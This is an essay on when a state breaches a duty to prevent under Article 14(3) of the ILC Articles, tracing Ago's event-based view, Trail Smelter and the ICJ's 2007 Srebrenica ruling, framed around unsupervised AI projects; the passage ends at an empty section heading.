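# When a State Breaches a Duty to Prevent: Article 14(3) of the ILC Articles and Unfinished AI Projects

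## How international law decides that a state has breached a duty

The law of state responsibility determines when a state has broken an international obligation and what it then owes to others. Many of these obligations are duties to prevent something, such as cross-border pollution, an attack on a foreign embassy or a genocide. Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaches such a duty when it fails to take proper care, or only when the thing it had to prevent happens.

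Suppose a company is building something dangerous on a state's territory, such as a chemical plant or an advanced AI system. The government knows about the danger but has done little to supervise the work, and the project has not yet hurt anyone. A rival state asks whether the host state has already broken the law. This matters because a state may take countermeasures only in response to an act that is already wrongful. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful measures meant to make another state end or repair its wrongful act, so this limit directly affects proposals to sabotage rival AI projects.

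There are broadly three views on when a state breaches a duty to prevent an event. On the event view, it breaches the duty only if the event happens. On the conduct view, it breaches the duty by failing to take due care, whether or not the event happens. On the wording view, whether breach requires the event depends on the terms of each duty. Much of the argument is about one sentence, Article 14(3) of the ILC Articles, which the International Law Commission completed in 2001.

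### The ILC Articles and their legal status

The International Law Commission (ILC) is a body of legal experts that drafts statements of international law for the United Nations General Assembly. It reports to the Assembly under a statute annexed to resolution 174 (II), according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*. Its work on state responsibility took almost half a century. According to the Council of Europe, the ILC took up the topic in 1955, and its first special rapporteur, F. V. García Amador, concentrated on the substantive rules about injuries to foreigners and their property. In 1963 the ILC appointed Roberto Ago and turned from these to the general rules on breach and its consequences. It published the resulting Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, or ILC Articles, with a long official commentary.

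The ILC Articles are not a treaty. The General Assembly only took note of them, in resolution 56/83 of 12 December 2001, according to an editorial note in a reprint of the International Law Commission (2001) report. The Articles bind states only so far as they match customary international law, which arises from the general practice of states when they accept that practice as law. In the commentary, the International Law Commission (2007) described its task as "codification and progressive development", so some provisions restate existing law while others may go beyond it.

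Courts began to rely on the text well before it was final. In 1990 the arbitrators in the *Rainbow Warrior* dispute between New Zealand and France cited with approval the drafts that later became Article 14. In 1997 the International Court of Justice cited a draft article from 1976 in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, a case between Hungary and Slovakia about dams on the Danube. The International Law Commission records that the Court used the draft to support the point, which it called "well established", that a state's responsibility is likely to be involved whatever the nature of the obligation it has broken. Courts use such language for existing law rather than proposals. But they endorse provisions individually, and approval of one article does not settle the status of another. The Commission is now studying compensation, with a first report in 2026, and its plan of work includes the legal status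 of Article 36, its own provision on the subject.

### Attribution and breach

Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations.

Attribution connects the conduct of particular people to the state. A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs at every level, from the head of government to a provincial inspector, and of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It is not responsible for the conduct of private persons as such. The International Law Commission illustrates this with the *Tellini* affair of 1923, in which assassins on Greek territory killed members of an international boundary commission. Jurists advising the League of Nations concluded that a state is responsible for such a crime only if the state neglected to take all reasonable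 measures to prevent the crime and to pursue and punish the criminals.

If a private company runs the dangerous project, its conduct is not automatically attributed to the state, but the state can be responsible for its own inaction. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, that someone else had laid mines in its waters and gave no warning to passing ships. The law draws no distinction in principle between omissions and positive acts, and claims based on omissions are at least as common.

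The other element is breach. Under Article 12, a state breaches an obligation whenever its conduct does not match what the obligation requires. A licence under the host state's own law is no defence, because international law alone determines whether an act is internationally wrongful. There is also no general requirement that the state intended harm, though particular obligations may include a mental element, as the prohibition of genocide does.

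This comparison depends on the distinction between primary and secondary rules, which Ago made the basis of the project. Primary rules set out what states must do, such as keep emissions below a limit, protect embassies or warn of mines. Secondary rules determine when a state has breached a primary rule and what follows. The ILC wrote only secondary rules, because codifying the primary ones would have meant restating most of international law. The distinction is harder to maintain for questions of timing. Article 14 is a secondary rule about when a breach occurs, but the commentary repeatedly refers back to the primary rule, because dating a breach requires knowing what the state had to do.

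#### Why damage is not a third element

The ILC declined to make damage to another state a general requirement for state responsibility, though lawyers have sometimes argued for one. Its standard example is a treaty that requires each party to enact a uniform law. A party that fails to enact it is in breach, and the other parties need not show any loss. The ILC reasons that a state that breaks a promise has already infringed the other side's right to performance. It adds that the damage from fishing in a closed season, or from taking too much water out of a river, may be distant or uncertain, and that states can sensibly want a firm commitment for that reason.

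*Rainbow Warrior* is the usual authority for the view that a breach does not require damage, but it supports that view less strongly than it first appears. The dispute followed the sinking of a Greenpeace ship by French agents in New Zealand in 1985. One argument in the arbitration was that reparation requires damage, but the parties later agreed that an affront to a state's honour or dignity is enough, even without financial loss. The tribunal then found that France had caused New Zealand damage of a "moral, political and legal nature". This can be read as showing either that damage is unnecessary or that the tribunal defined it very broadly. On both readings, a state can complain without having suffered a material loss.

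International law does not generally require damage for a breach, but a particular primary rule can. The International Law Commission wrote that some wrongs depend on causing actual harm, while others depend on failing to take precautions, "even if in the event no harm occurs". A duty to prevent could in principle be of either kind.

### Effort, outcome and the standard of care

An obligation of conduct is a duty to make the required effort, whether or not it succeeds. A lawyer who takes on a case, for example, must do competent work but need not win. An obligation of result is a duty to bring about a stated outcome by whatever means one chooses. A courier who promises delivery by Friday has failed if the parcel arrives on Monday, however hard the driver tried.

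Due diligence is the standard of care for judging effort, and it rises with the probability and gravity of the harm. A motorist may drive at a fair speed on a dry, empty road but must slow to a crawl on ice outside a school. The "best efforts" clause in commercial law sets a similar standard, which Trans-Lex's *Best efforts undertakings* defines as the effort one can expect from a reasonable party of the same kind in the same circumstances.

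The comparison with commercial law also shows why the classification might affect the date of breach. In continental European contract law, as OHADAC describes it, diligence is part of the content of a best-efforts duty, so proving that the debtor was not diligent proves breach. A lawyer who never opens the file has broken the contract before the court rules, arguably even if the client wins by luck. International law need not work the same way, but the conduct view clearly resembles this reasoning.

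Duties to prevent harm are usually obligations of conduct. Another ILC text from 2001, on transboundary harm from hazardous activities, requires a state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm or at least minimise the risk. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* describes this as a duty to make best efforts, not a guarantee that no harm will occur. It is less clear whether due diligence is only a standard attached to particular primary obligations, or whether there is also a general customary duty not to harm the rights and interests of other states. Penelope Ridings, whom the ILC appointed in 2025 as special rapporteur on due diligence, discusses this question in a lecture on the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast.

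In *Colozza v. Italy* (1985), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a man whom Italy had sentenced to six years in prison without his knowing about the trial. The Court treated the right to a fair hearing as an obligation of result, but it still examined what more Italy could have done to make the right effective, rather than relying only on the absence of the result. The International Law Commission concluded from this that the distinction between obligations of conduct and obligations of result may help determine when a breach has occurred but does not settle the question.

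### The three paragraphs of Article 14

Article 14 covers when a breach occurs and how long it lasts, with separate paragraphs for completed acts, continuing acts and duties to prevent.

Under paragraph 1, a breach by a completed act occurs when the state performs the act, even if the effects last for years. Under paragraph 2, a breach by a continuing act, such as unlawfully holding a diplomat, lasts as long as the act continues and remains contrary to the obligation. *Loizidou v. Turkey* illustrates the difference. After Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, the applicant could not reach her property in the north of the island. Turkey argued that the constitution of the Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus had expropriated the property in 1985. The taking would then have been an act completed five years before Turkey accepted the European Court's jurisdiction in 1990, and the Court could not have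 heard the complaint. The Court refused to give the 1985 constitution legal effect. The applicant therefore still owned the property, and Turkey's denial of access was a continuing breach that extended past 1990.

The disputed paragraph, paragraph 3, covers an obligation "requiring a State to prevent a given event". The breach "occurs when the event occurs" and lasts for as long as the event continues and remains contrary to the obligation. The ILC's example is the *Trail Smelter* arbitration (awards of 1938 and 1941), which concerned a Canadian smelter whose fumes drifted into the United States. The ILC considered that the breach of the duty to prevent the pollution lasted for as long as the smelter kept emitting it.

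The given event need not be the damage itself. In *Trail Smelter*, the event was the pollution, and any harm to crops or trees came afterwards. Not every such event continues. If a state has a duty to prevent the publication of certain information, publication may immediately defeat the duty's purpose, in which case the breach does not continue.

In its commentary to paragraph 3, the International Law Commission wrote that obligations of prevention are usually best-efforts obligations, which require a state to take all reasonable or necessary measures without warranting that the event will not occur. A state that did everything reasonable has complied even if the event occurs, so a breach requires a lack of care. But the text of paragraph 3 fixes the time of the breach by the event and does not mention care. The International Court of Justice had to reconcile the text with the commentary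 when it applied the paragraph to genocide in 2007.

### When a duty binds, when a state breaches it and when compensation is due

Discussions of prevention often run together three moments that the ILC Articles keep apart.

Under Article 13, a state can breach a duty only if the duty binds it at the time of its conduct. A mixed commission of the United States and Great Britain applied the same rule in 1855 to American ships from which British authorities had freed slaves. The umpire found that Britain had breached its duty to respect foreign property in the earlier incidents, when states still regarded the slave trade as lawful, but was not responsible for the later ones, which took place after, in his words, "all civilized nations" had prohibited the trade. But a duty can bind a state for decades without any breach, so showing that a duty to prevent is in force does not show that the state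 has violated it.

A state remains responsible for breaching a duty even after the duty ends. In 1986, France agreed to keep two of its agents on the Pacific island of Hao for three years, but it failed to return them after they left. The obligation had expired by the time of the 1990 award, but the tribunal held that France remained responsible for the earlier breach.

A state may owe compensation as soon as it breaches a duty, or later, but not before. Under Article 31, the obligation to make full reparation arises automatically from the wrongful act, without any demand from the injured state, but it covers only the injury that the act caused. If there is no financial loss yet, no compensation is due, although the breach may call for some other form of reparation. The fact that compensation requires damage does not mean that a breach requires it too.

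In a hypothetical case, a treaty that obliges a state to prevent toxic releases across its border enters into force on 1 January 2027. In March 2028 the state stops inspecting a plant that it knows to be unsafe. In June 2029 a toxic cloud crosses the border, and that autumn farmers on the other side lose their harvest. Nobody disputes that the duty binds the state from January 2027, or that compensation for the harvest is due only once there is a loss. The dispute is over whether the state is in breach throughout the fifteen months between March 2028 and June 2029. On the conduct view it is, but Article 14(3), read literally, puts the breach in June 2029.

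## The view that there is no breach until the event happens

The event view is older than Article 14(3), and its earlier version is blunter. Roberto Ago set it out in his seventh report on state responsibility, submitted in 1978 and published in a yearbook of the International Law Commission (1980). Under his proposed Article 23, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only if the event occurs "following a lack of prevention" on the state's part.

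### Ago's two conditions

Ago's test for breach requires both that the event happened and that a lack of vigilance by state organs made it possible. A host state is therefore not in breach if a mob storms an embassy that the police guarded properly, or if the police leave an embassy unguarded for a year and nobody attacks it. On the conduct view, the state is in breach in the second case but not the first.

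The immediate cause of the event is usually a private person or a natural force, but it can be the state itself. Ago's example is an army that destroys a hospital while bombarding another target because it did not take precautions.

The second condition includes a causal requirement that the event would not have happened if the state had behaved properly. Suppose the attackers would certainly have taken the embassy despite any guard the state could reasonably have posted. According to Ago, the state is then not in breach, whatever its police were doing. This makes the test harder for a claimant to meet than it first appears.

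Ago held that the wrongful act consists of the state's own conduct. He treated the event as a condition for that conduct to count as a breach, not as a third element of the wrongful act beside attribution and breach. He also distinguished the event from damage, since an ambassador who escapes an attack unhurt has still been attacked. He could therefore require an event without bringing back the general requirement of damage that the Commission had rejected.

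In July 1978 the International Law Commission adopted a reworded Article 23, together with Article 26, under which the breach occurs when the event begins and lasts as long as the event continues. In its commentary, the Commission decided that the breach, once the event has happened, should not be backdated to the first moment of carelessness. In the earlier hypothetical of the uninspected plant, the breach begins with the toxic cloud in June 2029 and does not include the preceding fifteen months of neglect.

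The Commission argued that it is often very hard to say when a state first became careless, and that inadequate precautions are not "even the mere inception" of a breach until the event occurs. The second argument mostly restates the event view. A breach that depends on later facts can also be dated to before those facts. Under Article 15 of the 2001 text, when several acts together make up one wrong, the breach dates from the first of them once enough have accumulated. The Commission could have chosen the same solution for prevention, so logic did not require it to refuse.

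### An obligation of result, but not a guarantee

Ago classed duties to prevent as obligations of result, which seems to mean that the host state fails if the event happens, however hard it tried. This worried several members of the Commission. Ago's reply, recorded in the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 1477th meeting* (1978), was that the classification depended on who chooses the means. A treaty that requires a state to post a guard outside an embassy creates an obligation of conduct. If the treaty instead requires the state to prevent attacks on the embassy, the state may post guards, close the street or arrest the ringleaders beforehand, and whether it has complied depends on whether an attack takes place.

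Ago said that duties to prevent normally extend only to what is reasonable and possible, so a state that took all adequate measures is not in breach even if the event happens. He allowed that a particular treaty might impose an absolute duty. He did not want the word "reasonable" in the article because the primary rule determines how much care a state owes, and the amount varies. For example, a state owes less care to an ordinary foreign visitor than to someone with special protection.

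Sompong Sucharitkul, a Thai member who supported the draft, added that a state must take greater precautions with nuclear tests than with most other activities, and must protect a visiting head of state more closely than a consul. He said that a poor country need not match the security measures of a great power, and that a state owes less diligence if the victims helped cause the event. Nikolai Ushakov, the Soviet member, was not persuaded that duties to prevent an event formed a separate category.

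The final wording is meant to rule out absolute liability. Stephen Schwebel, who chaired the Drafting Committee, explained in the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 1513th meeting* (1978) that some members feared Ago's draft would hold states responsible whenever the event took place, regardless of what they had done. Under the adopted text, there is a breach "only if, by the conduct adopted, the State does not achieve that result". Only the words "by the conduct adopted" express Ago's second condition.

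The International Law Commission's commentary is clearer than the article. The Commission wrote that states accepting such duties are not "underwriting some kind of insurance", and that a claimant must show that different conduct could have prevented the event. A state cannot defend itself merely by pointing to a prevention system that looks perfect on paper if the system fails in practice. But a neighbour has no claim before the event, even if it regards the system as clearly insufficient. Even glaring neglect of the unguarded embassy is therefore not a breach until the event happens.

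### The evidence from 1930

Part of Ago's evidence comes from the League of Nations' 1930 Hague conference to codify parts of international law. Its preparatory committee had sent governments a questionnaire on state responsibility. One question concerned private persons who cause damage to foreigners, and listed the authorities' failure to preserve order as a possible ground of liability. Ago pointed out that the question presupposed that the private act had occurred, and that no government objected to this.

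Another question asked whether a state becomes responsible by failing to exercise due diligence in protecting individuals, especially those with a recognised public character, such as diplomats. It did not mention any private act. Austria answered that "mere failure to exercise due diligence" obviously does not make a state responsible, and that a private person must actually have injured a foreigner. The committee then drafted a basis for discussion that made a state responsible for damage a foreigner suffered because the state was not diligent enough. The conference ended without deciding the point.

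Austria's reply is the best single piece of evidence for Ago's view, because it is a government's express statement on almost exactly the disputed question. The other replies are much weaker evidence. Ago conceded that the questionnaire never directly asked whether a state could be in breach before the event, so a government's failure to object is little evidence of its view.

Austria's reply and the committee's draft are also difficult to use as evidence because the conference was about responsibility for *damage* to foreigners. Austria required an injury, and the draft required damage. Read literally, both would make damage a condition of responsibility, and Ago and the Commission denied that it is one. Supporters of the event view therefore have to read "injury" and "damage" as loose words for the event. That reading is possible, but it makes the evidence less direct than Ago suggested.

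### What silence before an event proves

Ago also claimed, much more broadly, that no state had ever alleged a breach of a duty to prevent for negligence alone, when the event had not occurred. To his knowledge, no international tribunal had said, even in passing, that negligence was enough. He cited a long series of incidents in which the complaint came after the attack, including attacks on the Romanian and Hungarian legations in Bern in 1955 and 1958, on the United States embassy in Moscow in 1964 and 1965, and on the Soviet embassy in Peking in 1966.

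This may show that there was no breach before the attack, or only that nobody had a reason to complain of one. Ago acknowledged that a state has little interest in suing over a breach with no serious practical consequences, and that a lawsuit is too slow to remove a danger. He answered that diplomatic practice shows the same pattern as litigation.

The slowness of courts cannot explain why governments held back from diplomatic protests, which are quick and easy to make. But the lack of any loss to complain about affects diplomacy as much as litigation. An ambassador who wants more police outside the embassy tomorrow also has an obvious reason to ask for them politely instead of accusing the host government of breaking the law.

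Besides, states did raise concerns before the event. Ago noted in a footnote that a state might warn its host that the police guard seemed too small, and the Commission's commentary called such communications "very frequent". Both held that these were not claims, because they did not allege responsibility, but neither quoted an example. A note telling the host that it owes protection and is not providing it would be hard to distinguish from an allegation of breach. And if every complaint before the event counts as a mere warning, no complaint could contradict Ago's assertion.

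Frank Njenga, a Kenyan member, drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of practice. According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 1476th meeting* (1978), he observed that host states usually take precautions in advance because they owe the embassy protection. He thought one could say that a host has already breached that duty if it fails to take precautions when the embassy knows an attack is coming.

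The scholarship Ago cites is not very independent either, since the first work he cites for the view that there can be no breach before the event is his own 1939 lecture course.

A pattern of restraint supports a rule of customary law only if states held back because they believed they had no claim. Ago's survey showed that states held back, but not why they did. It still has some weight, because a state that alleged a breach in 1978, before any event had happened, would have had no settled practice of such claims to rely on, and the lack of precedent would have been a fair argument against it.

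### The 2001 commentary and *Trail Smelter*

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) kept the 1978 timing rule in Article 14(3) but dropped the separate article containing the words "only if". The commentary also describes duties to prevent as usually being best-efforts duties, a label lawyers associate with obligations of conduct. This looks like a retreat from Ago's classification.

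Supporters of the event view can reply that little of substance has changed, because Ago's draft also excused a state that had done everything reasonable. On this reading, a state has to answer for the event only if it failed to take reasonable care, and the breach begins when the event happens. The commentary describes the standard of care and the article sets the date of the breach, so they do not contradict each other.

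This reading is coherent and fits the words "occurs when the event occurs" better than any other, but the commentary gives it less support. On its face, a state breaches a duty to make its best efforts when it does not make them, and the Commission did not explain why there should be no breach until the event happens. The Commission also wrote "usually", which allows for duties of prevention with a different structure.

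The commentary's main example is again the *Trail Smelter* arbitration. The commentary treats the breach as lasting as long as the emissions, and adds that a state may progressively aggravate such a breach by failing to suppress the pollution. This follows from the Commission's 1978 view that a duty to prevent an event includes a duty to end it if it happens anyway.

The details of the case are in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941). The plant smelted zinc and lead in a gorge of the Columbia River in British Columbia, about seven miles from the border in a straight line. Under a convention of 1935, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage in the United States before 1932, and the two governments put four questions to a tribunal:

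1. Had the smelter caused damage in the state of Washington since 1 January 1932, and if so, what indemnity was due?
2. If it had, should the smelter have to refrain from causing damage in future, and to what extent?
3. What measures or regime, if any, should the smelter adopt?
4. What compensation, if any, was due on account of the tribunal's answers to the second and third questions?

In its first decision, in 1938, the tribunal found harm between 1932 and 1937 and awarded $78,000, according to InforMEA. In 1941 it held that no state has the right to use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. It limited this rule to cases "of serious consequence" with clear and convincing evidence of the injury.

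The order of the questions fits the event view, because the tribunal had to find damage before it could consider future restraint. The rule it announced also concerns causing injury, not risking it. But the two governments had negotiated the order of the questions in a convention, and it need not reflect a general rule. The tribunal noted that Canada had assumed international responsibility for the damage in the same convention, so it did not need to decide when Canada had first breached general international law. The statement that the breach lasted as long as the emissions is the Commission's own interpretation.

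Another part of the 1941 decision fits the event view less well. The tribunal imposed restrictions on the smelter even though it found no new damage since its previous award. However, it acted only after earlier damage had brought the dispute before it.

### Reasons for waiting until the event

If the historical evidence is thinner than Ago claimed, the event view needs reasons of principle. One is that the event shows the risk was real. Before it happens, the two states are arguing about a probability, often with poor information on both sides. Even in *Trail Smelter*, where fumes had been crossing the border for years and automatic recorders on both sides measured sulphur dioxide, the tribunal told the governments in 1938 that its data were inadequate for a permanent decision on all the questions before it. The governments gave it more than two further years. A tribunal judging a plant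 that had never leaked would have had even less evidence.

The event is imperfect evidence, though. A small and well-managed risk sometimes ends in disaster, and a reckless operator may run a dangerous plant for decades without one. Paul Reuter, the French member, accepted the argument only for risks that nobody could calculate in advance. If the host state's own inspectors have written that a plant is likely to explode, an explosion adds little evidence about the risk.

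The other reason for the rule is that it spares states from claims about harm that never happened. Juan José Calle y Calle, a Peruvian member, reminded his colleagues in 1978 that Latin American countries had once been victims of a "claims industry". Stronger states had exaggerated slight injuries to their nationals, and weak countries had paid for damage that was almost unavoidable. He wanted the article to cover only manifest failures of prevention.

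His history arguably supports the event requirement as well. The old claims, however inflated, at least concerned an injury. If carelessness alone were a breach, a powerful state could search a weaker neighbour's policing, border controls and factory inspections for a deficiency and then announce a breach. No government does all of these things well. A court would reject many such accusations, because due diligence does not demand perfection, but a state that wants to take countermeasures may act long before any court has heard the case. It is usually easy, by comparison, to establish whether an event such as an attack on an embassy has happened.

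A defender of the event view could fairly say that this seems to be its strongest argument, because it depends on how much one trusts states to judge each other's precautions rather than on what governments thought in 1930.

### Careless states that get lucky

The obvious objection is that the rule lets careless states avoid breach by luck. Suppose two states stop inspecting identical chemical plants on the same day, and a valve fails at each. The wind carries one toxic cloud over the border and the other out to sea. If the duty is to prevent toxic releases from crossing the border, only the state whose cloud crossed is in breach, although both behaved identically. Under Ago's causation requirement, a careless state also avoids breach by luck if the disaster was too powerful for any reasonable precaution to stop.

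Part of the answer is that bad luck never turns a careful state into a wrongdoer, because a breach requires a lack of care as well as the event. The state with the favourable wind escapes responsibility for its carelessness, but the state with the unfavourable wind has no grounds for complaint, since its own carelessness caused harm.

The rule also does not necessarily encourage neglect. A government has to decide on its precautions before it knows whether damage will occur. If neglecting a plant creates a 1% chance of $10 billion in damage abroad, and the state would have to pay in full, its expected liability is $100 million. If proper inspections cost $20 million and would remove the risk, the government has good reason to pay for them, even though the damage probably wouldn't occur without them.

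States that want neglect to be unlawful from the first day can also agree to a duty to take a specific precaution, such as inspecting every plant once a year. Ago excluded duties to take specified measures from his rule, so a missed inspection would be a breach whether or not the event happened.

These answers work reasonably well for broken windows, ruined crops and even serious industrial accidents, but much less well when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for. If neglect instead creates a 1% chance of $10 trillion in damage, and the state could pay at most $500 billion, the expected harm is $100 billion but the state's expected bill is only $5 billion. A government that looked only at its bill would refuse to spend $20 billion on precautions that were plainly worth it. Some harms, such as the destruction of a people, cannot be put right by any payment.

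## How the International Court of Justice applied the rule to genocide

In February 2007 the International Court of Justice applied Article 14(3) to genocide, a harm that no payment can put right. It held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, and that there would have been no breach without a genocide. Supporters of the event view have no better judicial authority than this judgment. But the Court dropped part of Ago's test, and it may have reconsidered the rest in November 2026.

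### Srebrenica and Belgrade

Bosnia and Herzegovina declared its independence in April 1992, and a war followed in which Bosnian Serbs fought for a state of their own, Republika Srpska. The Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, made up of Serbia and Montenegro and governed from Belgrade, supported the Bosnian Serbs. Srebrenica was a mainly Muslim enclave in eastern Bosnia that the United Nations had declared a safe area, with a Dutch battalion to protect it. The Bosnian Serb army, under General Ratko Mladić, took the town on 11 July 1995. Around 12 or 13 July, the army's leaders decided to kill the men of the enclave, and its forces murdered thousands of men and boys, mostly between 13 and 16 July.

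Bosnia had sued in March 1993 under the 1948 Genocide Convention, in which states undertake to prevent and punish genocide (Article I). The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) explains that the Court had jurisdiction only under this treaty, so it could not rule on war crimes or other abuses that did not amount to genocide. Bosnia argued that the whole war was a single genocide for which Serbia was responsible. The Court found genocide only at Srebrenica, and did not attribute it to Serbia. It also rejected the claim of complicity, because Bosnia had not proved that Belgrade knew of the plan to kill the men. On the remaining claim, that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide, Serbia contended that Article I required it only to punish the perpetrators, but the Court held that prevention was a separate legal duty.

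In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), the International Court of Justice thought the authorities in Belgrade "could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk" once the Bosnian Serb army had decided to occupy the Srebrenica enclave. On 14 July, the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, told the Serbian president, Slobodan Milošević, that he was seriously concerned and pressed him to get the Red Cross and the UN refugee agency access to the people there. Wesley Clark, an American general, later testified that he had asked Milošević how he could have let Mladić kill all those people, and that Milošević replied that he had warned Mladić not to do it but Mladić had not listened. Milošević denied having said this.

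The Court found that Belgrade's political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serbs gave it influence over them unlike that of any other party to the Convention. The links had weakened somewhat by 1995 but were still very close. *Breach of the Obligation to Prevent and Reparation Thereof* (Gattini, 2007) reports the peace negotiator David Owen's recollection that Milošević, fearing a bloodbath, had helped to dissuade Mladić from taking Srebrenica in 1993.

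Gattini nevertheless doubts the finding. He argues that long-standing hatred between two forces is not the same as a present danger of genocide, and that on the Court's own chronology nobody had decided on genocide before 12 July. He therefore thinks the most important question is how Belgrade behaved once the killing had begun, when it had only a few days to act. Among the judges, Peter Tomka thought Serbia could not have prevented the massacres, but Shi Jiuyong and Abdul Koroma thought it had missed an opportunity on 12 July, when the Security Council demanded that the Bosnian Serb forces withdraw.

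The Court can reply that the duty requires awareness of a serious risk, and that a risk can be serious before anyone has settled on a plan. It also did not need to decide how much effort would have been enough, because Serbia had not shown that it took any initiative.

Bildt met Milošević on the second day of the main killings, according to Gattini's chronology, and this still matters for the dispute about timing. To the extent that the case against Serbia depends on what it failed to do from then on, it concerns a failure to stop an event already under way, which is a breach under both the event view and the conduct view.

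### What the duty requires

The Court set out the law in paragraphs 428 to 432 of the judgment. It first classified the duty to prevent genocide as an obligation of conduct. A state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide so far as possible, but it does not have to succeed.

Ago had classed duties to prevent as obligations of result. Forlati (2011), in *The Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, observes that the Court instead followed the usage of a later special rapporteur, James Crawford, for whom an obligation of conduct is a duty of effort. The Court thus adopted Ago's rule on timing without the classification he had based it on.

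The Court said states must exercise due diligence, assessed on the facts of each case. How much a state must do depends above all on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit genocide or already committing it. This capacity depends on the state's distance from the events and its political and other links to those people, and the state may use it only as international law permits. A state that pays a foreign militia's officers must therefore do far more to restrain the militia than a state on another continent whose only link is an embassy in the country. The duty to prevent genocide does not by itself allow either state to invade.

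Gattini calls this approach audacious. Counsel for both Bosnia and Serbia had assumed that the duty depended on control over territory, but the Court replaced control with the much vaguer idea of influence. Almost any state may have some influence over a conflict. In 1993 Bosnia had seriously considered suing other states, including the United Kingdom.

A state also cannot defend itself by proving that its best efforts would have failed. The Court reasoned that such a claim is generally difficult to prove, and that several states acting together might have succeeded where one alone could not. Suppose three states each supply a third of a militia's ammunition, and the militia could keep fighting if it lost one supplier but not if it lost all three. Each state could truthfully say that its own embargo would not have stopped the militia. If that were a defence, all three could keep selling and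 none would be responsible.

The Court next distinguished failure to prevent from complicity in genocide. An accomplice must positively help the perpetrators and must know that genocide is under way or about to begin. A state fails to prevent genocide if it did nothing adequate when it knew, or should normally have known, of a serious danger. This difference decided the case because the evidence about what Belgrade knew was too weak to show complicity but strong enough to show a failure to prevent.

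### A duty that binds before anyone can breach it

In paragraph 431, the Court held that the duty to act arises as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. From then on, if the state has means likely to deter the suspected perpetrators, it must use them as the circumstances permit. But the breach occurs only when someone begins to commit genocide or another act listed in Article III of the Convention, such as conspiracy or attempt. If nobody does, a state that failed to act "cannot be held responsible *a posteriori*".

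Those last words mean that the state has not broken the law if the event never happens, not just that it cannot be sued later. In the same sentence, the Court wrote that the event "must occur for there to be a violation".

The Court treated the date the duty arises separately from the date of the breach, so it saw no contradiction in a duty that arises before the breach. It said it would be "absurd" for the duty to arise only when the killing starts, since its whole purpose is to stop the killing from starting. It cited Article 14(3) for the date of the breach.

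This is logically consistent, and domestic law has a similar rule. In common-law countries, a motorist must drive carefully from the moment she pulls out, but a pedestrian can sue her for negligence only if her carelessness hurts him.

However, a common lawyer would say that the motorist had already breached her duty of care, and that the claim fails for lack of damage. The ILC Articles do not treat damage as a separate element of responsibility, so if the event is a condition of responsibility, it has to be part of the breach itself. A state can then fail for months to do what the Convention requires without violating it, which is hard to reconcile with the definition of breach in Article 12.

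The table below compares how the Court's test, Ago's test and the conduct view apply to a state that knows of a serious risk of genocide.

| What happens | Ago's test | The Court's test (2007) | Conduct view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state takes reasonable care, but genocide occurs | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| The state is careless, genocide occurs, and care would have averted it | Breach | Breach | Breach |
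| The state is careless, genocide occurs, and care would not have averted it | No breach | Breach | Breach |
| The state is careless, but neither genocide nor another listed act occurs | No breach | No breach | Breach |

The third row makes the event requirement harder to defend. For Ago, the event showed that the state's carelessness had made a difference, but the Court's test does not require it to have made one. Suppose two governments each ignore clear warnings about a militia they finance. One militia commits genocide and would have done so whatever its sponsor did. The other abandons its plan because its commander dies. Only the first government is in breach, although neither government's inaction affected the outcome.

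One practical argument for the event view still holds after this change. Waiting for the event stops states from accusing each other of carelessness over genocides that never happened, whether or not the carelessness would have caused one. But a defender of the Court's test can no longer say that the event proves the carelessness mattered.

### How much authority paragraph 431 has

In paragraph 429, two paragraphs before it adopted the event requirement, the Court limited the reach of its reasoning. It listed other treaties that require states to prevent certain acts, including torture, terrorist bombings, and attacks on diplomats and United Nations personnel. It said that the content of the duty varies with each treaty's wording and the nature of the acts to be prevented. It did not "purport to establish a general jurisprudence" for all duties of prevention, and it left open whether states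 have a general duty, outside particular treaties, to prevent others from violating international law.

This seems to confine paragraph 431 to genocide, but the Court called Article 14(3) "a general rule of the law of State responsibility" and ended paragraph 429 by saying that it might still need to refer to rules that apply beyond genocide. The natural way to reconcile the two paragraphs is to treat what Article I requires of a state as particular to the Genocide Convention, and the rule on when a state breaches a duty as part of the general law, which should apply elsewhere too.

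That still leaves some room for argument about other treaties. Whether a duty is one to prevent a given event depends on its terms, and in paragraph 429 the Court refused to generalise about other duties. A state that relies on paragraph 431 in a dispute over river pollution, for example, would first have to show that the treaty imposes a duty to prevent a given event, and not simply to take certain precautions.

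The requirement that genocide occur affected the result of the case. The Court relied on it to confine its examination of Serbia's conduct to Srebrenica, the only place where it had found genocide, so it never asked whether Serbia had done enough about the risk of genocide in the rest of Bosnia. Still, the passage about a genocide that never happens could be seen as a remark the Court did not need to make, and lawyers give such remarks less weight. Genocide did occur at Srebrenica, and Bosnia's complaint about the other places concerned mass atrocities that had happened, where the question was whether they were genocide. The Court did not have before it a serious danger that had passed without harm.

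The Court also gave little reasoning on the point. It quoted Article 14(3) without examining state practice or the weaknesses in Ago's evidence. The parties gave it little help, as neither had much reason to argue about a genocide that had not occurred. According to Gattini, Bosnia's counsel first addressed the duty to prevent on the last day of the first round of oral argument, for fear of weakening the main claim that Serbia had itself committed genocide.

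Paragraph 431 is good authority that Article 14(3) is part of general international law and applies to the duty to prevent genocide, but it is much weaker authority on which other duties the article covers.

### The 1993 orders

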